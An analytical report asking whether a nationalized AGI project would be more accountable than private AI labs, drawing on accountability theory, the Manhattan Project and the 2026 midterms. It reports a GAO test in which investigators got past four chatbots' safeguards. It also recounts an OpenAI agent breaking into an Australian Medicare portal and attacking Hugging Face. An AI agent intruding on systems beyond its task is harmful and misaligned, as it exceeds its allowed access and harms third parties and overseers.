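# Whether a Nationalized AGI Project Would Be More Accountable Than Private AI Labs

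## The two arrangements and the case for each

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though the exact threshold is disputed. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, describes AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. This definition doesn't specify how many kinds of work a system must master to qualify. "Superintelligence" usually means AI much smarter than humans.

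In the United States, private companies are trying to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was far more involved. Since 2024 a growing number of people have proposed that the government take over the work, or at least own part of it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The proposal alarmed Max Tegmark, who responded in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). By the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had each suggested some form of public stake in the AI companies.

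People call nearly all of these proposals nationalization. In this report, a nationalized project is AGI development that a government owns or directs, whether its own staff or contractors do the work. A private lab is a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) without government ownership or direction. Some writers define nationalization differently. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that definition, hardly any private labs would be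 left to compare with a public project.

### Forms of state control

The weakest form is a voluntary accord, in which companies make promises at the government's request but break no law if they fail to keep them. A mid-2026 executive order on reviewing frontier models worked this way. According to Fortune (2026), Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text and did not want anything to hinder the American lead over China. He later signed a version that described the reviews as voluntary collaboration.

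Minority shares make the government a part-owner of AI companies. Under Altman's idea, each leading AI company would give 5 percent of its equity to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take direct stakes, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The government has already taken a stake in a chip company, acquiring 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025.

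How much power a stake gives the government depends more on its terms than its size. A non-voting share brings only money, while a "golden share", like the one the Trump administration obtained in U.S. Steel, can carry a veto however small the holding. The government can also have influence without owning shares. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* recounts that in November 2026, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. The government had no stake in Nvidia at the time.

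Under compelled use, the state leaves ownership alone but orders a company to supply what it wants. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude, Anthropic's model, made this form of control a practical worry for the industry. Futurism took it as a sign that Washington had begun taking what it used to request. A lab under such an order is hard to classify by any definition, since the government directs only some of its work.

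Majority ownership lets the state choose the board, and through the board the managers. Sanders's plan of June 2026 falls just short of a majority. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future*, a hostile account, describes it as a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a government-run wealth fund. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to "block decisions" it judged bad for citizens. With half the shares and a veto, the government could prevent management from doing much of importance against its wishes.

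The arrangement at the far end is a single government-run project, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. But public ownership has also taken a more open form in the United States. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that took charge of hydroelectric power in the region after Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for the government's dam and factories at Muscle Shoals. The TVA sells electricity to the public, and a project on that pattern would need much less secrecy than one that treats AGI as a weapon.

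Most proposals for a single project treat it as a weapon, or something close to one, which would bring it under the rules for secret government work. Classification legally restricts information to people who have a security clearance and a need to know. A special access program limits access more than its classification level alone requires. Congress would have some control over the project through appropriations, the laws that permit agencies to spend public money for a stated purpose. The agency in charge would probably also have an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates the agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress.

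### The case for public control

The best-known forecast of a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. No such project exists as of December 2026, though the period he gave has not passed.

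He argues that if superintelligence can design new weapons and speed up every kind of research, a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks the labs cannot protect such a lead, because their security is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained models. The lead also matters for safety, since a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure that it controls its systems, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. From this he infers that the state will step in. In his chapter *IV. The Project*, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power, and the government supplies a "sane chain of command" in place of "random CEOs".

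The security step has some independent support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be impossible without government help. But the government could help a private lab without owning it, by guarding its data centers and leaving its board in charge.

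Altman, whose company such a project would absorb, is more tentative in his support. According to Futurism, he said in March 2026 that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that he did not know and that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Futurism quotes, thinks Altman does not want nationalization now.

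Sanders argues that the public has a claim to own AI because companies trained their systems on books, songs, code, research and conversations that generations of people produced. For him, the most important question is "who will own and control that future". Under his plan, public officials would sit on the companies' boards and vote the public's shares, and voters could in principle replace the politicians who appoint those officials.

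In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) is angrier and addresses accountability more directly. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of "oligarchs" who have given the public no reason to trust them. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who still works there although he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He also cites a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, which he reads as allowing regulators to block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do about a billion dollars of damage. He writes that most people have "no visibility into the labs" and cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

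The strongest form of the complaint against private labs is that a few people are imposing a risk on everyone else, who cannot inspect the work or remove those in charge. Elections offer a way to remove officials. It is less clear whether public ownership would let anyone inspect the work, since a classified project would hide at least as much as a company does.

### The case against

Thierer's main objection concerns innovation. He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which rival firms find out what works, whereas under public ownership officials would have to decide in advance which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He also sees dangers for free speech, and for freedom more generally, when a government controls an information technology. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, so he is defending private labs under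 ordinary law. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, warned in June 2026 of a "Central Government AI".

Reason adds that nobody knows which companies will matter. A decade ago, politicians wanted to treat Facebook as a public utility because its dominance looked permanent. Then the share of American teenagers who used it fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, and in November 2025 a federal court held that regulators had failed to prove that its parent company, Meta, had a monopoly. Reason suggests that regulating Facebook as a utility might have made its dominance permanent. This is a fair warning against assuming that today's leading labs will stay ahead, but it does much less to address worries about what a leading lab will do next year, while it still leads.

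Other critics doubt the analogy with the bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that governments would fight to control AGI if it were a single all-powerful oracle and army. But it argues that if AGI is more like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and data, the state can protect AGI's military uses without running the whole industry. Tegmark instead argues that a national program to get to AGI first would be a "suicide race", an objection that also applies to private racing.

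The objections most relevant to accountability concern how ownership could change the state's behavior. Kalash, who favors small, passive public stakes, warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or challenge its market power. The government would be the company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. He would therefore put any stake in a separate fund, limit or suspend its voting rights, and keep it away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Sanders's plan also involves public shares, but he wants the voting rights because they bring control.

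Concentration of power is the other worry, and Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship supports it. He describes a robotic army and police force that obey a dictator perfectly and so remove the risk of a coup or revolt. The same mechanism would work for an American leader, but he trusts American checks and balances because they "have held for over 200 years", a line that Dubach highlights in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by contrast, argues that the traditional checks were not designed for power this concentrated. It says a national project would need new ones, comparable to the nuclear chain of command, to keep any one person or group from using the technology unchecked. Much of the disagreement over nationalization is about which of these two views is right.

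### Where things stood in December 2026

Private companies still develop the frontier systems, and the government's role remains near the weak end of the range. In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"; the name does not mean that anyone has built a superintelligence.) According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

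On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leading members are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sit on it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

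The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on topics including "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned the companies they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Officials would therefore have to rely on their existing powers to punish a company.

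The Accord got a timetable on December 3, when the Force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the independent board committees by the same date. Each company hires its own auditor, and the committee belongs to its own board. The Force, the outside body that follows this work, answers to the president.

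Congress may take more interest. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' conduct over the previous two years. The task force itself is a separate Justice Department unit that will pursue foreign interference and fraud in AI.

### Accountability as a separate question

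An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a legislature, a board or an electorate, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Many of the arguments above are not about accountability in this sense. Thierer's argument about discovery concerns how fast and how well the technology develops. Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage concerns security, and his doubts about startups concern competence.

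Security, talent and speed don't determine whether a project is accountable. A government project might keep every secret from China, employ the best engineers and finish first while almost nobody outside the executive branch knew enough to question it. A company might leak its models and miss its deadlines but still be accountable, because courts, customers and regulators punished it for both.

Under a "sane chain of command", the president could stop a reckless project director with an order, but nobody in that chain could stop the president. Only Congress, the courts and the voters could do that, and their ability to do so would depend partly on how much of the project they could see.

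## What accountability requires and how to compare it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. Critics had long complained that the European Union lacked accountability, and Bovens wanted a way to check whether they were right. He thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he kept his definition narrow enough to test against facts.

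Bovens divides the relation into three stages: information, questioning, and judgment with its possible consequences. The first stage includes justifying the conduct when something has gone wrong. In the second, the forum can challenge both the information and the conduct. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a company that testifies to a committee and is not punished has still had to account for itself, provided that somebody could have punished it. The consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation.

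One forum can judge an organization's conduct and leave punishment to another. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past the safeguards on all four within 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The companies replied in writing. GAO agreed with Anthropic that its trials were too few for statistical significance, but disagreed with OpenAI and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied usable information. GAO can't fine an AI company, so any penalty would have to come from elsewhere. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI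 risks.

### Control, openness, legitimacy and good conduct

A government can direct an AI project by giving orders, or by requiring a license before a company trains a model, without anyone having to explain their actions. Bovens calls this control, and treats accountability as the kind of control that works by making people explain what they have done. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) draws the same distinction within the US Constitution. The president's veto is part of checks and balances because it stops a bill before it becomes law, while impeachment holds an official accountable after the fact.

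Accountability can still influence conduct beforehand, because people who expect punishment may behave better. But this has limits when the harm is irreversible. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to hold an inquiry. Accountability could help prevent this only through deterrence or by exposing smaller failures first. Anyone whose main worry is extinction therefore has good reason to care more about prior control.

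Transparency isn't sufficient for accountability either. A lab can publish a long safety report that no particular body has the job of reading or the power to act on. But a closed committee of legislators with security clearances can question an official and cut the project's budget without the public knowing. That would be accountability with very little transparency, and it's the kind a classified project could most easily have.

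Legitimacy is the right to hold power. Grant and Keohane think accountability partly depends on it, since both sides have to recognize the standards and the forum's right to apply them. But a legitimate actor can still escape scrutiny. An elected president might have the right to start an AGI project and then run it so secretly that nobody could question his decisions. A company with no public mandate might still be held accountable if it lost a lawsuit and had to pay for the damage it caused.

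Bovens also observes that Americans in particular often use "accountable" as praise, to mean roughly fair and responsible. A lab whose managers happened to be careful would deserve that praise, but nothing would compel their successors to be careful too.

### The mechanisms under each arrangement

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics:

- Hierarchical accountability runs from subordinates to superiors inside an organization.
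- Supervisory accountability runs between organizations, as when member states oversee the World Bank.
- Fiscal accountability gives funders the power to demand reports and withhold money.
- Legal accountability makes actors justify themselves in court under formal rules.
- Market accountability comes from investors and consumers who can take their money elsewhere.
- Peer accountability comes from similar organizations, whose cooperation the actor needs.
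- Public reputational accountability comes from a wider public whose opinion affects the actor's standing.

They leave out elections because the world has no common electorate. Keohane's earlier list of eight mechanisms, in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), included elections, and a comparison within the United States needs to include them too.

| Mechanism | Nationalized project | Private lab |
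|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The president and the agency head can replace the project's director | The chief executive can dismiss managers and researchers |
| Supervisory | Congressional committees and an inspector general can investigate, if they have access | The board can replace the chief executive, and regulators can act where the law gives them power |
| Fiscal | Congress can refuse money or attach conditions to it | Agencies that fund work by contract can demand reports or stop paying |
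| Legal | Courts can enforce statutes and constitutional rights, though secrecy and immunity can block a case | Courts can enforce contracts, civil liability and criminal law, but most constitutional rights don't bind a company |
| Market | Very little, unless the project sells services as the Tennessee Valley Authority sells power | Customers can leave and investors can withhold capital |
| Peer | Cleared scientists and allied governments can refuse to cooperate | Rival labs and outside researchers can test released models and criticize them |
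| Public reputational | The press and public can respond to leaks and official releases | The press and public can respond to products, incidents and disclosures |
| Electoral | Voters can replace the president and members of Congress | Voters can replace only the officials who make rules for the company |

The number of filled cells is a poor measure of accountability. Grant and Keohane argue that market, peer and reputational accountability all require widely available information. The hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal mechanisms can work when only a few people know the facts, and a court can sometimes examine evidence in private. Classification would therefore leave a nationalized project answering mostly to its superiors, congressional overseers and funders. An unclassified public project would keep more of the right-hand column's advantages, while a private lab doing secret work for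 the Pentagon would lose some of them.

The market row also fits Bovens's definition badly. A customer who cancels a subscription imposes a consequence, but usually hasn't questioned the company or heard its explanation. Market pressure can still matter, but without this exchange, a lab could lose customers because of a rumor or keep them through a serious failure that none of them knew about.

Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, use a shorter list of legal, political, bureaucratic and professional accountability. Legal accountability has its own row in the table, and bureaucratic accountability mostly matches the hierarchical row. Political accountability covers elections and much of what Congress does. Professional accountability, in which experts answer to the standards of their field, is closest to the peer row, though it can also operate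 inside a single agency or company.

Romzek and Dubnick applied their list to NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They argued that the official investigation focused too narrowly on technical and managerial causes. In their view, NASA's efforts to satisfy political and bureaucratic demands had distracted it from professional standards, which had been its strength in the 1960s. They feared that the reforms after the accident would move it further from those standards.

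This interpretation of one agency and one accident counts against the assumption that adding forums always helps, but it can't establish that political oversight generally makes technical projects less safe. A nationalized AGI project might answer to more officials than a private lab does and still listen less to its own engineers. Investors who want an early product launch could distract a company in much the same way.

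### Those who delegate power and those who live with the results

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to the people who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. The two can conflict. Governments created and fund the World Bank, for example, so under the delegation model its managers should answer to finance ministers, but under the participation model they should answer to the poor people whose lives the Bank's projects change.

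Supporters of a government AGI project mainly argue that its authority would be delegated by voters, who choose the president and Congress, who in turn appoint and fund the people running it. Aschenbrenner's phrase "random CEOs" makes sense as a complaint that no public body authorized those executives to decide how the world gets AGI.

When defenders of private labs argue about accountability at all, they rely more on participation. Grant and Keohane classify market, peer and reputational mechanisms as participatory, and private labs are more exposed to all three. In Reason's example, teenagers abandoned Facebook without having to persuade an official to act for them.

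Ackerman and Sanders mix the two models. Their complaints begin with the people affected, but their remedy is to hand power to elected officials, which is delegation. In a working democracy this shift can seem harmless, because voters both empower the government and live under its decisions. Grant and Keohane accept that elections satisfy both models. But the models diverge when voters can't see what the government is doing, or when the harm falls on people who can't vote.

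Foreigners are the clearest example. Grant and Keohane warn that a powerful democracy can be highly accountable to its citizens and still treat outsiders badly, sometimes because its citizens benefit. They find a similar problem in companies, whose shareholders have little reason to object to profits made at others' expense. Most people can't vote in American elections and own no part of an AI lab, so neither chain of delegation starts with them.

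### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent harmed an outsider of this kind, the Australian government. OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

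The information stage began late. OpenAI had started a wide review of its agents' behavior after they attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By August 12 its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on September 10, by emailing an address that takes cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI attributed its own four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026).

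Services Australia had not detected the intrusion itself, so the Australian authorities' response depended on an email that OpenAI chose to send. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the agency had missed the intrusion. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (2026) reports that the choice to disclose such an incident lay entirely with the company.

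Questioning was more vigorous. Albanese complained to Altman directly, a taskforce reviewed the government's response, and Australia's signals intelligence agency helped with a forensic investigation. OpenAI faced a parliamentary hearing on October 6. That month both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring companies to report breaches by their agents. Parliament also questioned the government. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the emails, which made them public, and they showed delays by both the government and OpenAI.

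Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations on November 10 but withheld its findings about the breach, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes.

OpenAI faced few consequences beyond bad publicity. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026) reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences. It also says that the agent broke no current law. That seems too confident, since Australia prohibits computer intrusions and Marles had said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken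 the law. Without an investigation or a trial, those questions were not resolved.

Developers may face greater consequences for future breaches. The Australian government plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and it plans AI legislation in 2027. It will also consider a new offense for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent their models from causing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) says that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report incidents, but the recommendation itself is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

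### The same breach by a classified project

Suppose a classified American government project had run the agent and the breach had otherwise been the same. Its staff might have found the intrusion in their own logs and reported it to their superiors. The decision whether to tell Australia would then have been about national security. Disclosure could reveal the agent's capabilities, and breaking into a foreign government's computers looks like espionage even if the agent was only looking up health statistics. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so the matter could have ended there if the United States had stayed silent.

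A nationalized project might still have warned Australia, a close intelligence ally of the United States, and a private warning between agencies might have reached the right people faster than OpenAI's email did. But the warning would probably have been secret too, so Australian senators and the public might never have learned there was anything to ask about.

Questioning would have moved to Washington, where members of Congress with the necessary access could have examined the project's director in a closed session. The Australian parliament had no comparable way to make an American official appear. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate that a secret agency would lack, because it had business with the Australian government, which had refused to exempt it from copyright law for training its models.

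At the last stage, the government project does better in one respect. The president or an agency head could have shut the agent down and dismissed the director the same day, whereas Albanese could only complain to Altman. Congress could also have cut the project's funding. But the project itself would have been less likely to face criminal punishment. Bovens found in 2007 that most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability, and a foreign prosecutor would also face the difficulty of charging another state. According to Grant and Keohane, outsiders can consistently hold a powerful state to account only through its peers and its reputation, and in this case the state's reputation would suffer only if the secret came out.

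OpenAI could also have kept quiet, so the actual case is weak evidence that private labs disclose what they should. However, Australia can pass a law requiring companies that operate there to report future breaches, a power it doesn't have over a classified project run by the United States.

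## How far elections constrain security programs

Voters can't directly remove a federal program manager. The manager answers to the head of an agency, who answers to the president, who answers to voters. Members of Congress also answer to voters, and they can question the agency head and change the law that governs the program. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation, in which each level gives power to the one below it and should receive explanations in return.

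The lower links depend mostly on competence and attention. An agency head has to understand the work well enough to notice when a manager is hiding a problem, and the president and Congress must be able to notice when the agency head is hiding one. Voters have a harder task, because they have to know that the program exists, connect its results to somebody on the ballot, and care about it more than prices, health care and every other issue their single vote has to cover. A second-term president can't run again, so voters can punish only the president's party, and a fast project could finish between elections.

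Public ownership should make it easier for voters to assign blame, since a president who runs an AGI project can't say that a company was responsible, but voters can't blame the president for a program they have never heard of.

### The Manhattan Project

The government kept the Manhattan Project secret from voters through the congressional elections of 1942 and the presidential election of 1944, when Franklin Roosevelt was reelected. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, and it had cost about $2 billion by the time Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

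Most of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project either. In 1944 it authorized $800 million for the project, roughly $12 billion in today's money, through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024) counts seven, including Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House. Either way, fewer than 2 percent of the 531 members knew what they were funding, and the rest could hardly have explained the vote to their constituents.

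Some legislators asked questions. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, recalled in a memo that Congressman Engel had insisted on visiting the project to check stories about waste until Patterson talked him out of it. The War Department also refused to let a committee visit the site near Pasco, Washington. When the project needed more money in 1945, Patterson asked a House subcommittee in closed session to let him move other War Department funds into an account called "Expediting Production".

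Harry Truman should have been better placed than most to find out about the Manhattan Project, because as a senator he chaired a committee that investigated corruption and incompetence in defense work. In June 1943 his staff began asking about land purchases near Pasco, where the government was building the Hanford plutonium plant, though OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an official history, notes that he did not realize what they had found. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, telephoned him on June 17. In the transcript reproduced in *Truman* (2005), Stimson describes himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world who know about it". Truman accepted this and dropped the matter. He seems to have learned part of the secret anyway, because in a letter the next month he described the site as a plant for a secret weapon. But he had no official briefing, and he did not use his committee to get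 one.

Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still wasn't briefed. But his predecessor, Henry Wallace, learned of the research in July 1941 and attended the meeting that October at which Roosevelt ordered it to proceed, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). So the vice presidency didn't carry a right to know. Roosevelt decided whom to tell, and he also kept the secretary of the navy out of the discussions. Truman learned the outline only after Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him a full account on April 25, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

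Secrecy may well have been the right choice in a war against Germany and Japan, and a supporter of a classified AGI project could make the same argument about China. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the use of the bomb, but they could judge it only after the bombs had fallen. While the Manhattan Project was running, elections could constrain it only if Roosevelt worried about how voters would react once they found out.

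The Manhattan Project's influence extended beyond the war. Aftergood (2014) traces several practices of later secret programs to it, including black budgets (spending whose purpose the government conceals) and minimal notice to Congress. He also notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, so plenty of information escaped without making the bomb an election issue. Congress has since created permanent intelligence committees, so a secret AGI project would probably have more informed overseers than the Manhattan Project did. But voters would still depend on those overseers to act on information they couldn't make public.

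### Whether elections change security policy

Barack Obama campaigned against much of George W. Bush's security policy and then kept a lot of it, including military detention without trial and broad electronic surveillance. He greatly expanded drone strikes. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, tried to explain this in *National Security and Double Government* (2014).

Glennon argues that the United States has two sets of governing institutions. The visible set, which he calls Madisonian, is the president, Congress and the courts. The other is a network of several hundred people who manage the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies. He calls it Trumanite because Truman signed the National Security Act of 1947, which created much of the modern security state. In his account, the network makes most security policy, and elected officials mainly lend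 it legitimacy.

He points to the managers' expertise, tenure and incentives, not to a conspiracy. They stay in place longer than politicians do and expect more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Politicians have similar incentives, since a president who overrules the security agencies will be blamed for the next attack. Much the same would apply to AGI. A new president who inherited a secret project and heard that China was six months behind would find the project very hard to stop.

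Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, explains the same continuity differently. In *Power and Constraint* (2012) he argues that courts, Congress, journalists and government lawyers had already forced Bush to change his most contested programs before Obama took office. Obama therefore kept policies that had survived a good deal of scrutiny.

Some elections have also changed policy quickly. Obama ordered the CIA's secret prisons closed two days after his inauguration. Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the National Security Agency within months of returning to office in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that presidents can't control the network of security officials. But voters don't have much influence over a program they can't see, even if the president can fire its managers.

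Goldsmith's account weakens Glennon's thesis but gives little support to the idea that elections constrain security programs, because he credits other institutions with most of the constraint. The end of the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records fits this pattern. The program continued through the elections of 2008 and 2012. Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents that revealed it to the public.

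Congress could in principle make up for voters' ignorance by supervising secret programs on their behalf. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart finds that its members have little electoral reason to do so, and that Congress puts less effort into overseeing intelligence than into overseeing other policy areas. Few voters ask about intelligence, and few organized groups reward legislators for mastering it. A member who spends years learning how a secret agency works can't tell constituents about the best results. Committees also guard their own jurisdictions and budget powers, even when this makes oversight as a whole worse.

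A nationalized AGI project might escape part of this problem because of its size. If it spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, power plants and construction, many members of Congress would have contractors and jobs in their districts, as they do with fighter jets. They would pay attention to the project, but many would focus on keeping the money coming. Zegart's findings give no reason to expect them to put as much effort into checking whether the project's safety tests were any good.

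### The November 2026 midterms

AI policy was much more public in 2026 than intelligence policy usually is, and the midterms tested whether voters would act on it. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate as of December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The most quoted evidence that AI contributed is an exit poll reported by NBC, in which 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, but for "AI data centers". The difference in wording matters because a person could vote against a noisy building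 nearby without having any opinion about AGI. The CBS figure is also not independent confirmation, since the encyclopedia entry *2026 United States elections* lists both networks among the users of a single survey by the polling firm SSRS.

This kind of question lets people name as many major factors as they like, and nearly nine in ten voters also named the cost of living, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026). Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI came last, at 1 percent, when the firm asked what drove people's votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be true because many voters cared about AI but very few cared about it most.

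Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants Congress to slow AI development, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. That seems plausible, though polls can't establish it. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which found that people who opposed local data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation can't show how many people changed their vote.

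The local results are easier to interpret because voters were deciding a single issue at a time. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek event, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

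Politicians also seem to have reacted before the election. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania grew more skeptical of data centers as it approached, according to Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, though Abbott still lost. A nationalized project would answer to the president, whom the midterms affected least. Trump, who can't run again, kept supporting construction, and days after the election he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad.

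### What voters were reacting to

Data centers are large and loud, and people blame them for higher electricity bills. In a survey reported in The Conversation, people explained their opposition to data centers in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28 percent of the answers, quality of life in 15 percent and utility costs in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

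The vote was about more than buildings. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centers, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. Mamo heard voters complain that the world was changing faster than they could control. The data center was probably the only part of AI development that some of them could vote against.

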